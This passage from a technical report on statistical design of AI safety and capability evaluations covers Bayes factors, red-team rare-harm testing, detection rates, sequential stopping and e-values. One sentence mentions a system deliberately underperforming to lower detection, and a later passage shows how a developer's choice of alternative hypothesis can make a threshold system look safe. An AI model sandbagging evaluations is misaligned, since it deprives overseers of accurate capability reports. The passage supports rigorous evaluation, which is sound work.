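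The second result is that, if H0 is true, BF10 reaches a cut-off *c* with probability at most 1/*c*. Any data set with a Bayes factor of at least *c* satisfies *P*(*D* | H0) ≤ *P*(*D* | H1)/*c*, by the definition of the Bayes factor. Adding up over all such data sets gives

$$P(\mathrm{BF}_{10}\ge c\mid H_0)=\sum_{D:\ \mathrm{BF}_{10}\ge c}P(D\mid H_0)\ \le\ \frac{1}{c}\sum_{D:\ \mathrm{BF}_{10}\ge c}P(D\mid H_1)\ \le\ \frac{1}{c}.$$

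With a cut-off of 10, the probability of misleading evidence for H1 is thus at most 10%, whatever the number of runs. The actual probability is usually much lower, and was 1.1% at twenty runs. Likewise, if H1 is true, the probability of a Bayes factor of 1/*c* or less is at most 1/*c*.

The first identity can also be restricted to the results that count as strong evidence for H1. When H0 is true, the average Bayes factor among those results equals the chance of strong evidence under H1 divided by the chance under H0. At twenty runs that is 58.4% divided by 1.1%, or about 52. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016), in *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, call this ratio of power to false-positive rate the rejection ratio. They recommend reporting it with a study's design and reporting the Bayes factor with the results. They argue that the Bayes factor has a complete frequentist justification,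 and that the prior under H1 only determines where the test has most of its power. A reviewer who distrusts priors might accept a Bayes factor on those grounds.

The justification assumes that H0 is exactly right. The proof uses *P*(*D* | H0) both as the denominator of the Bayes factor and as the process that produces the data, so the data must come from the stated likelihood, with *p* drawn from H0's analysis prior. H1 can be wrong about the system, provided its prior is a proper distribution (one that adds up to 1) and the developer fixes it before seeing the data. The proof does not use the design prior.

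For a point hypothesis, the condition on the prior means that *p* is exactly 0.1. A system with *p* = 0.2 has a 20% chance of passing six or more of twenty runs, twice what the bound allows. For an H0 that covers a range, the bound holds on average over the prior but can fail for particular values inside the range. In Kelter and Pawel's trial with 110 patients, the chance of strong evidence for H1 is 0.16% averaged over all *p* up to 0.2, but 2.5% at 0.2. Both are within the bound, but a developer who gives a reviewer only the average understates the chance of misleading evidence at 0.2.

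The condition on the likelihood can fail much more severely when runs are not independent. Suppose a system gives the same answer whenever it sees the same item, so that twenty recorded runs are really two independent attempts, each copied ten times. A system with *p* = 0.1 passes at least one of the two attempts 19% of the time. It then has ten or twenty recorded passes, and the formula for independent runs gives a Bayes factor of more than 4,700 in favour of the false hypothesis.

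## Mathematical results: which hypotheses an evaluation of a given size can separate

Some evaluations can't work at any affordable size, and a planner can often find this out with one line of arithmetic. When runs are independent, their Bayes factors multiply, so the logarithms add. Each run contributes some average amount to ln BF10, and *n* runs contribute *n* times as much. If H0 puts the success probability at *p*₀, H1 puts it at *p*₁ and H1 is true, that average is

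$$D(p_1\,\|\,p_0)=p_1\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}+(1-p_1)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}.$$

This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *On Entropic Tilting and Predictive Conditioning* (2022) equates it with the expected log Bayes factor, and *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) describes it as the rate at which evidence accumulates against the wrong hypothesis. On the log scale, the cut-off for strong evidence is ln 10, or 2.30. Dividing 2.30 by the divergence gives the number of runs at which the expected log Bayes factor reaches the cut-off.

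Distinguishing *p* = 0.55 from *p* = 0.50 takes about 460 runs, because the divergence is 0.55 ln 1.1 + 0.45 ln 0.9, or about 0.005 per run. An evaluation limited to 100 runs is too small to separate these hypotheses, so it should address a different question.

| H0 | H1 | Expected ln BF10 per run if H1 is true | Runs to reach ln 10 if H1 is true | Runs to reach ln 10 in favour of H0 if H0 is true |
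|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.154 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.0050 | 460 | 459 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.059 | 40 | 69 |
| 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.033 | 69 | 40 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.00039 | 5,953 | 7,492 |
| 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.00031 | 7,492 | 5,953 |

A gap of five percentage points is much easier to detect near 0 or 1 than in the middle, because pass counts vary less by chance there. But very hard and very easy items are still poor at separating systems, because a difference in ability hardly changes the success probability on them. Suppose a more capable system has twice the odds of passing every item. On an item that the weaker system passes half the time, *p* rises from 0.50 to 0.67, and 41 runs bring the expected log Bayes factor to ln 10. If the weaker system passes 1% of the time, *p* rises only to about 2%, and the same evidence takes 610 runs. If it passes 99% of the time, the same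 evidence takes about 1,500 runs. On items harder or easier still, both hypotheses predict the same result on practically every run, so the result provides almost no evidence for either.

The divergence can be very different depending on which hypothesis is true. If H0 is that the system never succeeds and H1 is that it succeeds 1% of the time, a single correctly scored pass rules out H0, so the divergence is infinite when H1 is true. But if H0 is true, each failure adds only 0.01 to the log Bayes factor in H0's favour, so strong evidence requires 230 failures in a row.

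### The spread around the expected value

An evaluation whose expected log Bayes factor is ln 10 has only about an even chance of producing strong evidence. *Using evidence to make decisions* (Jenkins, 2020) compares two possible shapes for a spectral line using each of 1,000 simulated measurements. The average log Bayes factor corresponded to odds of about 33 to 1, but individual measurements ranged from almost no evidence to well over 100 to 1. Jenkins also quotes Alan Turing's wartime result that if the log Bayes factor in favour of the true hypothesis is normally distributed, its variance must be twice its mean.

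Turing's result extends the feasibility test to give a rough sample size. For the log Bayes factor to have an 80% chance of passing ln 10, its mean must exceed ln 10 by 0.84 standard deviations, which requires a mean of about 5. The planner therefore finds the number of runs by dividing 5, instead of 2.3, by the divergence. For 0.55 against 0.50, this gives about 990 runs. For 0.1 against 0.3, it gives 32 or 43, depending on which hypothesis is true, close to the 42 from the exact calculation.

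Switching to significance tests wouldn't make the problem much easier, because the Kullback-Leibler divergence also limits frequentist tests. *A Bayesian One-Sample Test for the Mean of Functional Data* (2026) cites the Chernoff-Stein lemma for this limit. If the false-positive rate stays below a fixed bound, the chance of missing a true alternative can fall exponentially with *n*, but the exponential rate can't exceed the divergence.

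### Evidence for an exact value builds slowly

The quick test applies to two point hypotheses. It is far too optimistic about a true H0 when H1 includes H0's value, as the Beta(3, 7) alternative did earlier. Let H0 be *p* = 0.5 and let H1 spread *p* evenly between 0 and 1. Under H1 every number of passes from 0 to *n* is equally likely, so the Bayes factor in favour of H0 is

$$\mathrm{BF}_{01}(k)=\frac{n+1}{2^{n}}\binom{n}{k}.$$

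The Bayes factor favors H0 most when exactly half the runs pass, and its value is then close to √(2*n*/π). This maximum first reaches 10 at 156 runs. At that size, 78 passes is the only result that counts as strong evidence for H0, and a system with *p* = 0.5 has a 6% chance of producing it. Giving that system an 80% chance of producing strong evidence for H0 takes roughly 810 runs. Raising the maximum Bayes factor to 100 takes about 15,700 runs, a hundred times as many as for 10.

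Evidence against H0 accumulates faster than evidence for it. A system that passes 109 of 156 runs (70%) gives odds of about 29,000 to 1 against *p* = 0.5. As *A Bayesian One-Sample Test for the Mean of Functional Data* explains, this asymmetry arises because H1 includes values arbitrarily close to H0's, whereas if H1 is true, the single point H0 is some distance from the true value.

Datta, Guha and colleagues (2025) report in *On Bayes factor functions* that, with an ordinary prior, BF10 shrinks only as 1/√*n* when H0 is true, while BF01 shrinks exponentially in *n* when H1 is true. Their "inverse-moment" prior, like the normal moment prior, puts little weight on values near H0's, and it makes evidence for a true H0 grow exponentially in √*n*. They warn that such rates can mislead in small samples. Changing the prior also changes the claim, because an alternative that excludes small departures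 from 0.5 can't be used to argue that there are none.

### Hypotheses that cover a range

A deployment decision rarely depends on whether *p* equals some exact value. *Second-generation p-values* (2017) argues that finite data can never confirm a point hypothesis, because it is too precise. Even a Bayes factor that favours an effect of exactly zero does not by itself show that the effect is negligible, because the alternative hypothesis may include few small effects (*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, 2026). *Can Bayes Factors "Prove" the Null Hypothesis?* (2019) shows that, with a large enough sample, the data can support the point hypothesis while rejecting, by the same standard, a value arbitrarily close to it.

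The usual remedy is an interval hypothesis, which includes all the values that the decision-maker would treat the same way. Suppose H0 is "*p* is between 0.45 and 0.55", H1 covers the rest of the range, and both priors are flat. If exactly half the runs pass, the Bayes factor for H0 reaches 10 at about 50 runs, compared with 156 for the point hypothesis *p* = 0.5. A system with *p* = 0.5 needs roughly 190 runs for an 80% chance of strong evidence, instead of 810. Fewer runs are needed because the evaluation no longer has to distinguish 0.50 from 0.51.

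Safety cases involve a similar choice of claim. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) contrast the claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the claim that the probability of a given level of harm is at most some percentage. A developer might justify greater confidence in the second claim. In an evaluation, "*p* is below 0.2" is easier to support than "*p* is zero", and it is closer to what a capability threshold requires.

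A threshold hypothesis can still be too lenient. Let H0 be *p* ≤ 0.2 and H1 be *p* > 0.2, with the flat priors that Kelter and Pawel used in their lung cancer example. A flat prior over the whole range gives H0 prior odds of 1 to 4. Suppose a large evaluation finds a pass rate one standard error below the threshold. The posterior probability that *p* is below 0.2 is then about 84%, or odds of 5.3 to 1. Dividing by the prior odds gives a Bayes factor of 21 in favour of H0. Most people would not call a result so close to the threshold strong evidence of safety. The Bayes factor is large because H1 puts most of its weight on values far above the threshold, such as 0.6 and 0.8, which the data rule out.

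Under these priors, a system with *p* exactly at the threshold has about a 29% chance of producing strong evidence for H0 and about a 2% chance of producing strong evidence for H1, however many runs the developer adds. A system slightly above the threshold has nearly the same chances unless the evaluation is large enough to detect the difference. This is consistent with the 10% limit on misleading evidence because that limit holds on average over H1's prior, most of which is far from 0.2. If H1 instead covers only 0.2 to 0.4, the two ranges are equally wide, the same pass rate gives a Bayes factor of 5.3, and a system at the threshold has a 9% chance of producing strong evidence in each direction. A reviewer can also require a gap between the hypotheses, such as *p* ≤ 0.1 against *p* ≥ 0.2, if either verdict would be acceptable for systems in between.

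### The objection that Bayes factors depend on arbitrary priors

Some Bayesian statisticians think this sensitivity disqualifies the method. Yao and Gelman (2020), in *Holes in Bayesian Statistics*, object that the Bayes factor depends strongly on features of the prior that barely affect the parameter estimate. For example, they compare a model that includes a coefficient, likely to be around 1 in size, with a model that leaves it out. Widening the coefficient's prior from a standard deviation of 10 to 1,000 changes the Bayes factor by a factor of about 100 but leaves the estimate essentially the same.

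A success probability can't exceed 1, which limits how much the width of H1's prior can affect the Bayes factor in ordinary evaluations, but not for rare behaviours. Suppose a system produces one harmful output in 1,000 runs, and H0 is a rate of 1 in 10,000. If H1's prior on the rate *p* is uniform from 0 to 1, the data favour H0 by 91 to 1. If it is uniform from 0 to 0.01, they favour H1 by 1.1 to 1. Both priors give an estimated rate of about 0.2%. Smaller differences between priors matter too. *A Review of Bayesian Hypothesis Testing and Its Practical Implementations* describes a pass-or-fail example where three supposedly uninformative priors give similar estimates but Bayes factors of 0.09, 0.6 and 0.91.

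Yao and Gelman also object to the assumption that one of the candidate models is true, since enough data will single out one model even if all are wrong. They accept Bayes factors for truly discrete questions, such as whether a person was at the scene of a crime. They also accept them when the "models" are values of a continuous parameter, since comparing those values is ordinary Bayesian inference.

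Defenders of Bayes factors concede much of the first point. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) agrees that Bayes factors are more sensitive to priors than parameter estimates are, and concludes that choosing the prior is a central part of the work. *Bayes factor hypothesis testing in meta-analyses* advises against very vague priors, which bias the evidence towards H0. *How to quantify the evidence for the absence of a correlation* replies more generally that the prior is part of the model. A silly prior can produce a silly result, but so can a silly likelihood, and critics can object to either. Datta and colleagues propose reporting the Bayes factor as a function of the prior's settings, so readers can see how the conclusion changes.

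This reply works when the prior expresses something people can reasonably debate, such as whether a dangerous system would pass 30% or 80% of a set of tasks. It is much less convincing for a default prior that nobody defends as a description of the system. Interval hypotheses avoid testing point values that nobody believes, but the results still depend on the prior, as the threshold example shows. Yao and Gelman make a related criticism of flat priors, which turn an estimate one standard error above zero into odds of 5 to 1 that the effect is positive. During planning, the parties can calculate the Bayes factor of every possible result under several priors before any data exist. If the choice of prior changes which results count as strong evidence, they can settle the matter before anyone knows whom it will favour.

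### Rare behaviours and the evidential ceiling

Evaluations for rare harms often produce no harmful outputs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines how strong the evidence from such a result can be. Red-teaming means trying to provoke a system into harmful behaviour. Kaur defines an evaluation's evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a fixed budget, with separate ceilings for evidence of safety and evidence of danger. For a fixed set of prompts, the strongest possible evidence of safety is a result with no harmful outputs.

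Let H1 be a harm rate of *p* and H0 a rate of *rp*, where *r* is less than 1. If the *n* runs are independent, a clean sheet has the Bayes factor

$$\mathrm{BF}_{10}(0)=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^{n}\approx e^{-np(1-r)}.$$

To lower the odds of H1 by a factor of 10, the exponent *np*(1 − *r*) must reach ln 10. With a harm rate *p* of 1 in 10,000 and *r* = 0.5, this requires 2.303 / 0.00005, or about 46,000 runs (Kaur's exact figure is 46,049). At a harm rate of 1 in 100, the same reduction in odds takes 458 runs, fewer than the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

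A single harmful output is also weak evidence about the rate, because it is twice as likely under H1 as under H0 and so multiplies the odds by only 2. If one occurs in 46,049 runs, the runs without a harmful output multiply the odds by 0.1. The combined factor is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, which favours the lower rate by 5 to 1. Strong evidence for the higher rate would require at least seven harmful outputs in the same number of runs.

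Kaur's figure of 46,049 runs is the size at which observing no events becomes strong evidence, but a planner also needs to know how likely that outcome is. If the true rate is the lower one, 46,049 runs produce 2.3 events on average, and the chance of observing none is only 10%. An evaluation of this size would be inconclusive about 89% of the time if H0 is true and 81% of the time if H1 is true. To have an 80% chance of strong evidence for whichever hypothesis is true, the evaluation needs around 300,000 runs.

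Separating a harm rate from half that rate takes more data than testing some other hypotheses. One reproduced example may be enough to show that the system can produce the output at all. Kaur gives such an example a Bayes factor of 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the procedure reports a false positive.

Better elicitation also helps. Let *q*₁ be the chance that one complete attempt by a red team finds harm if the system is dangerous, and *q*₀ the chance if it is acceptable. If an expert writes a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last, they count as one attempt. A failed attempt multiplies the odds of danger by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀). With *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.1, this factor is 1/9, which a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 runs to match at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the team succeeds against 90% of both dangerous and acceptable systems, a failure doesn't change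 the odds, so a high attack success rate doesn't prove that an evaluation is good. These numbers are illustrative, and evaluators would have to measure *q*₁ on a model known to have the capability.

Kaur also derives the cut-off from how bad each kind of error is. If releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds are even, a test with no failures has to change the odds by a factor of 100. Separating a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 20,000 this way takes 92,097 runs. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and it covers only the prompts tested. If real users send different requests, even a very long series of runs with no failures places no limit on the harm rate in deployment without a further assumption.

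### A model of detection rates

A suite of tests usually covers several levels of a capability, and it may detect some levels better than others. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this with three main assumptions. Evaluators can order tests along a single scale of danger, *y*. Each level has a test sensitivity *r*(*y*), the rate at which the tests detect a system that can reach that level. The evaluators then report the highest level detected. The model also rules out false positives, because a system always fails tests above its true level *y*ₜ. The probability of detecting that the system has crossed a threshold *y*\* is then

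$$P(\text{detect})=1-\exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

In one scenario, danger is measured on a scale from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. The weaker of two suites has a constant sensitivity of about 0.5 per unit of danger, so its chance of missing a system at level 10 is just under 10%. If the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has built harder tests, the chance of a miss rises to 40%. If the threshold is also above level 6, the chance of a miss can exceed 80%.

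These chances convert into Bayes factors. Let H1 be that the system is at level 10 and H0 that it is below the threshold, and count only whether any test above the threshold detects something. With no false positives, H0 guarantees no detections, so when nothing is detected, BF10 equals the chance of a miss under H1. That result favors H0 by about 12 to 1 with the constant suite and 2.5 to 1 with the suite that has the drop. Strong evidence for H0, meaning at least 10 to 1, requires the sensitivity summed from the threshold to the system's level under H1 to be at least ln 10. At a sensitivity of 0.5 per unit, the suite can therefore provide strong evidence only against levels at least 4.6 units past the threshold, and finding nothing is almost no evidence that a system hasn't just crossed it.

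Bova and colleagues say that their numbers are illustrative and that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They considered published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that test frontier models, and found it hard to infer sensitivities from the reported results. A system that deliberately underperforms would also lower the true sensitivity without the evaluators knowing. The formula is still useful for checking a planned suite, because a developer who can't justify a sensitivity for the levels just above the threshold has no basis for treating a lack of detections at those levels as evidence of safety.

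## Simulation studies: stopping early and planning with wrong assumptions

The calculations so far fix the number of runs in advance, which is often wasteful. If a system passes its first three runs, the Bayes factor for *p* = 0.3 over *p* = 0.1 is already 27, yet a developer who planned 42 runs must still pay for the other 39.

*Bayes factor design analysis* compares three designs. The first fixes the sample size. In the second, which is open-ended, the researcher computes the Bayes factor after every observation and stops once the evidence is strong in either direction. The third adds a maximum sample size to the second. The simulation Stefan and colleagues describe for a sequential design starts from a minimum sample (ten people per group in their example) and adds one observation at a time until the Bayes factor passes a cut-off. Repeating this 10,000 times under each hypothesis gives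 a distribution of final sample sizes and the share of studies that stop at the wrong cut-off.

Pass-or-fail runs again need no simulation, because a planner can update the probability of every pass count after each run and remove the counts that have crossed a pass mark. The table shows the results for *p* = 0.1 against *p* = 0.3 with cut-offs of 10 and 1/10. In each cell, the first figure applies if *p* = 0.1 and the second if *p* = 0.3.

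| Design | Average runs | Strong evidence for the truth | Misleading evidence | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 42 runs | 42 / 42 | 88% / 85% | 0.7% / 1.5% | 11% / 13% |
| Check after 20 runs and after 42 | 27 / 28 | 90% / 86% | 1.6% / 4.4% | 8% / 10% |
| Check after every run, at most 42 | 18 / 15 | 91% / 89% | 5.7% / 7.8% | 4% / 3% |
| Check after every run, no limit | 18 / 15 | 94% / 92% | 5.9% / 8.2% | 0% / 0% |

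Checking after every run cuts the average number of runs by more than half, but misleading evidence becomes several times as common. A sequential evaluation stops when the Bayes factor is just past 10, sometimes during a temporary swing, while a fixed one often ends with a Bayes factor far beyond 10. In a simulated example from *Bayes Factor Group Sequential Designs*, an effect exists, but the Bayes factor favours "no effect" by more than 3 to 1 after about 20 observations. After about 50, it favours an effect by more than 10 to 1.

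A stricter cut-off restores reliability. With cut-offs of 50 and 1/50, the chance of misleading evidence is at most 2%, and by a standard approximation the evaluation takes about 33 runs on average if *p* = 0.1 and 27 if *p* = 0.3. This design needs fewer runs on average than the fixed design and always reaches a verdict, but the developer can't know in advance how many runs it will take.

Stopping early also distorts the estimated pass rate. A system with a true pass rate of *p* = 0.3 has a 26% chance of reaching its third pass, and therefore stopping, within six runs. Its observed pass rate is then at least 50%. A developer who needs an estimate as well as a verdict should plan for the estimate separately.

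### Checking in batches

Laboratories usually run evaluations in batches, so checking once or twice is more practical than checking after every run. *Bayes Factor Group Sequential Designs* gives a way to plan such checks without simulation when the estimate is approximately normal. Each cut-off on the Bayes factor corresponds to a cut-off on the *z*-statistic, which is the estimate's distance from the null value in standard errors. The *z*-statistics at successive checks have a known joint normal distribution, so software can calculate the chance of stopping at each check. With checks at *n*₁ and *n*₂, the average sample size is

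$$E(n)=n_1\,P(\text{stop at the first check})+n_2\,P(\text{continue}).$$

Under the second design in the table, a system with *p* = 0.1 has a 69% chance of stopping after 20 runs, so the average number of runs is 0.69 × 20 + 0.31 × 42, or about 27. One extra check saves 15 runs on average but raises the chance of misleading evidence from 0.7% to 1.6%.

The analysis prior also determines how early each verdict becomes possible. Stefan and colleagues compare two priors on the difference between two groups. The default prior is wide and centred on zero. The informed prior, which experts supplied for a replication study, is centred on 0.35 standard deviations with a scale of about 0.1. If the observed difference is exactly zero, then by a normal approximation the evidence for "no effect" becomes strong at about 250 people per group under the default prior and about 120 under the informed one.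 The informed prior gives a more specific prediction, so the data can contradict it sooner.

### The dispute over optional stopping

Frequentists have long warned that checking the data repeatedly and stopping at a favourable moment produces too many false positives. Some Bayesian methods have the same problem. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (Schultzberg and Frånberg, 2026) reviews the rules that technology companies use to compare two versions of a product. One common rule stops the test when the probability that version B is better exceeds 95%. With a flat prior, this is identical to checking an ordinary significance test repeatedly. Another popular rule, which stops the test when the expected loss from a wrong choice is small, has a false-positive rate of about 50%.

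Stopping on a Bayes factor is different because, if *p* = 0.1, each run multiplies the Bayes factor by 1 on average, so it does not grow on average, however many runs the tester makes. This makes it a martingale, and Ville's inequality limits the chance that it *ever* reaches a cut-off *c* to 1/*c*. The 10% limit on misleading evidence for H1 therefore still applies if the tester checks after every run and never stops for H0, and the actual chance is then about 6%.

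Stopping early also doesn't change how to interpret the Bayes factor. Three straight passes have probability 0.027 if *p* = 0.3 and 0.001 if *p* = 0.1. The tester's decision to stop there depends only on the results, so it affects both probabilities equally and the ratio is still 27. If systems with *p* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.3 are equally common, evaluations that stop with a Bayes factor of 27 involve the stronger kind 27 times as often as the weaker kind. Stefan and colleagues conclude that a sequential Bayesian design needs no correction for repeated checks.

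De Heide and Grünwald (2021), in *Why Optional Stopping Can Be a Problem for Bayesians*, accept the mathematics but question whether it applies to the priors researchers use. The mathematical result is about averages over systems drawn from the stated priors. Many researchers use default priors they don't believe, so the reported odds need not match how often each hypothesis is true. Some default priors also depend on the experimental design, so it isn't clear which prior applies when the design changes midway.

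In the running example, the problem arises whenever *p* is neither 0.1 nor 0.3. Suppose the tester stops only when there is strong evidence that *p* = 0.3. A system with *p* = 0.15 has roughly a 35% chance of eventually producing that evidence, and a system with *p* = 0.2 is certain to produce it, after about 150 runs on average. If the tester can stop in either direction, a system with *p* = 0.2 ends with strong evidence for 0.3 in about 56% of evaluations and for 0.1 in the other 44%. None is inconclusive, although both hypotheses are false. With a fixed 42 runs, 44% of evaluations would have been inconclusive. Open-ended stopping therefore depends on having the right list of hypotheses, and a maximum number of runs provides some protection when the list is wrong.

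The guarantee is also weaker for false negatives, the errors that matter most for a safety case. A point H0 gives an unconditional limit on false positives, but when H1 covers a range, false negatives have only the averaged limit from the threshold example. Schultzberg and Frånberg point out that this limit also leaves out studies that reach their maximum size without a verdict. The unconditional limit protects a drug regulator because the company wants to show an effect, but a developer who argues inability wants to show that the capability is low, so the reviewer gets only the averaged limit.

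### E-values: a bad guess costs runs

The reviewer can get an unconditional limit by making the dangerous claim the null hypothesis. For example, the null could be "the system passes at least 20% of the time", while the developer expects the pass rate *p* to be 0.1. The score starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, and each failure multiplies it by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. The average multiplier is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.125 = 1 if *p* is exactly 0.2, and below 1 if *p* is higher.

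The Bayes factor for *p* = 0.1 over *p* = 0.2 is what statisticians call an e-value, a nonnegative score whose mean is at most 1 whenever the null is true. By Ville's inequality, any system that passes at least 20% of the time has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching a score of 10. This limit is new in that it holds for every dangerous value of *p*, not just on average over them.

The developer's guess affects how quickly the score tends to rise, if it rises at all. If *p* is 0.1 and the developer guesses correctly, the expected logarithm of the score reaches ln 10 after about 63 runs. It would take 89 runs with a guess of 0.15 and 144 with a guess of 0.05. With a guess of 0.02, each pass multiplies the score by 0.1, and the failures don't raise it enough to compensate, so the score tends to fall and the developer will probably never prove the case. Whatever the guess, a dangerous system's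 score has at most a 10% chance of reaching 10, so a reviewer can accept the result without sharing the developer's view of the system.

The runs can have different success probabilities, as long as a dangerous system has at least a 20% chance of passing each run given all the earlier results. Copied runs violate this condition, because an exact copy of a failed run has no chance of passing. Using an e-value therefore protects against a bad prior, but not against counting the same failure twenty times.

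The limit also applies to one test at a time. A developer who tests twenty dangerous capabilities could expect as many as two false claims of inability if the system had all twenty. Schultzberg and Frånberg describe a correction for companies that run many experiments. If past experiments suggest that a fraction *q* of effects are real, the company replaces the Bayes factor with (1 − *q*) + *q* × BF10. With *q* = 0.3, this mixture reaches 20 only when the Bayes factor reaches 64. But estimating *q* takes at least 200 comparable past experiments, far more than most capability evaluations can draw on.

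### Confidence sequences for a benchmark

A tester who wants to estimate a success rate can run a separate e-value test for every possible rate. The rates not yet rejected form a confidence sequence, a confidence interval that remains valid however often the tester checks the results. A 95% sequence has at most a 5% chance of ever excluding the true rate. A developer could stop as soon as the whole interval lies below 0.2.

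Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, build such sequences for a language model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions. Earlier models' answers provide a prediction *p̂ᵢ* of how likely the new model is to answer each question *i* correctly. The tester then chooses questions one at a time, at random but not necessarily with equal probability. If the tester picks question *I* with probability *q*(*I*) and the answer scores *Z* (1 if correct, 0 if not), an estimate of the accuracy over all *N* questions is

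$$\Phi=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat p_i+\frac{Z-\hat p_I}{N\,q(I)}.$$

The first term is the predicted accuracy, and the second corrects it using the question just asked. The mean of Φ is the true accuracy even if every prediction is wrong, because the correction cancels the errors on average. To test a candidate accuracy *m*, the tester multiplies that candidate's score by

$$E(m)=1+\lambda\,(\Phi-m),$$

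where λ is a stake chosen before the answer arrives and small enough to keep the score from going negative. If *m* is the true accuracy, the mean of *E*(*m*) is 1, so the score is an e-value. If *m* is wrong, a well-chosen stake makes the score grow until the test rejects *m*. Hsu and Shekhar call this testing by betting.

The betting method is compared with a likelihood-ratio method, which divides the predicted probability of each answer by its probability under the closest pattern of question difficulties with average accuracy *m*. The likelihood-ratio method gains evidence as fast as possible when the predictions are perfect. If they are imperfect, the errors directly reduce the evidence and accumulate across questions, whereas in the betting method they mainly add noise.

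Hsu and Shekhar tested both methods on five artificial models and 500 questions. They based four of the models on records from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark on which the earlier models averaged 26%, and made up the fifth by hand. Both methods were slower on the three artificial models that differed most from the earlier ones, though the betting method slowed down less. No rule for choosing questions was best in every case, and choosing them uniformly at random worked surprisingly well.

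Uniform choice does well partly because the stake is limited. When every question is equally likely, the largest positive stake against a candidate accuracy of 0.2 is 0.83. If the rule gives some questions only a tenth of that probability, the largest stake falls to 0.10, because one surprising answer to a rarely chosen question would change Φ a lot. Favoring informative questions therefore has a benefit, but it requires much smaller stakes.

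The results are preliminary. Each setting in the main comparison had only 16 simulated runs. Hsu and Shekhar also warn that the algorithm they implemented, which checks a grid of candidate accuracies, doesn't in general have the guaranteed coverage. The guarantee also applies only to accuracy on those 500 questions, while a safety case usually needs a claim about a wider class of tasks.

### What a wrong design prior does to the plan

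With a wrong design prior, a planner only misjudges the chance of success. A planner who is sure that a capable system has *p* = 0.3 expects 42 runs to give strong evidence for H1 with probability 85%. The chance is 32% if *p* is 0.2, 63% if it is 0.25, and 96% if it is 0.35. These errors don't cancel, so a planner who thinks 0.2, 0.25, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4 equally likely should expect a 75% chance, even though the average is still 0.3. Such a prior should be based on the forecasting record. With a sequential design, a wrong prior mainly affects how much computing time the developer reserves.

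A wrong *analysis* prior is more serious. *Bayes Factor Group Sequential Designs* mentions that the expected log Bayes factor in favour of H1 is largest when H1's prior matches the truth. This should appeal to medical regulators, because a company that exaggerates its drug's effect in H1 weakens its own case on average.

The same property creates the opposite incentive for a developer who argues that a system lacks a capability. Suppose that *p* is 0.2 and H0 is *p* = 0.1. If H1 is also 0.2, each run adds 0.044 on average to the log Bayes factor for H1. If H1 is 0.3, each run adds only 0.019. If H1 is 0.5, each run subtracts 0.148, and after about 16 runs the expected result is strong evidence for H0. The developer can therefore make a system at the danger threshold look safe by setting H1 well above that threshold. The reviewer should choose H1, or at least insist that it include values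 just above the threshold.

### When every hypothesis is false

In *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) call a model misspecified when none of its parameter values reproduces the process that generates the data. They point out that an experimenter who plans with a Bayesian model relies on it both to choose the experiment and to interpret the results.

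The simplest example is again a system with *p* = 0.2 in a test of 0.1 against 0.3. On average, each run changes the log Bayes factor by

$$p\ln 3+(1-p)\ln\tfrac{7}{9}=1.350\,p-0.251,$$

which is zero at the dividing line of 0.186 found earlier. At *p* = 0.2 the average change is just 0.019 in favour of 0.3, so the direction becomes clear only slowly:

| Runs, with *p* = 0.2 | Strong evidence for 0.3 | Strong evidence for 0.1 | Inconclusive |
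|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| 100 | 44% | 19% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 11% | 5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

More runs strengthen the evidence for a false hypothesis. For a system with *p* = 0.18, the evidence instead favors 0.1 over 0.3. With enough runs, its developer could report overwhelming evidence for 0.1, although the system passes nearly twice as often as that hypothesis implies.

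Berk (1966) proved the general result in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Under fairly mild conditions, the posterior concentrates on the parameter values whose predictions are closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Here that divergence is 0.026 for *p* = 0.3 and 0.044 for *p* = 0.1. The difference, 0.019, is the average evidence per run for 0.3 over 0.1. The Bayes factor correctly identifies the better approximation without measuring whether either one is good.

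Including 0.2 among the hypotheses solves this problem, but a wrong likelihood is harder to fix. Suppose that each batch of runs has its own success rate, which varies around the system's long-run *p*. The batch rate follows a Beta(2, 18) distribution if *p* = 0.1 (standard deviation about 0.07) and a Beta(6, 14) distribution if *p* = 0.3 (standard deviation 0.1). Later sections discuss what could cause such variation in real evaluations. The developer carries out 42 runs in one batch and analyses them as independent runs with a fixed *p*.

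The chance of misleading evidence is then 7.7% instead of 0.7% if *p* = 0.1, and 11.2% instead of 1.5% if *p* = 0.3. The second figure exceeds the supposed limit of 10%. Adding runs to the same batch raises both chances, because the extra runs measure that batch's rate more precisely, not the long-run rate. As the number of runs grows, the chances approach 10.7% and 12.6%, the probabilities that the batch's rate falls on the wrong side of 0.186.

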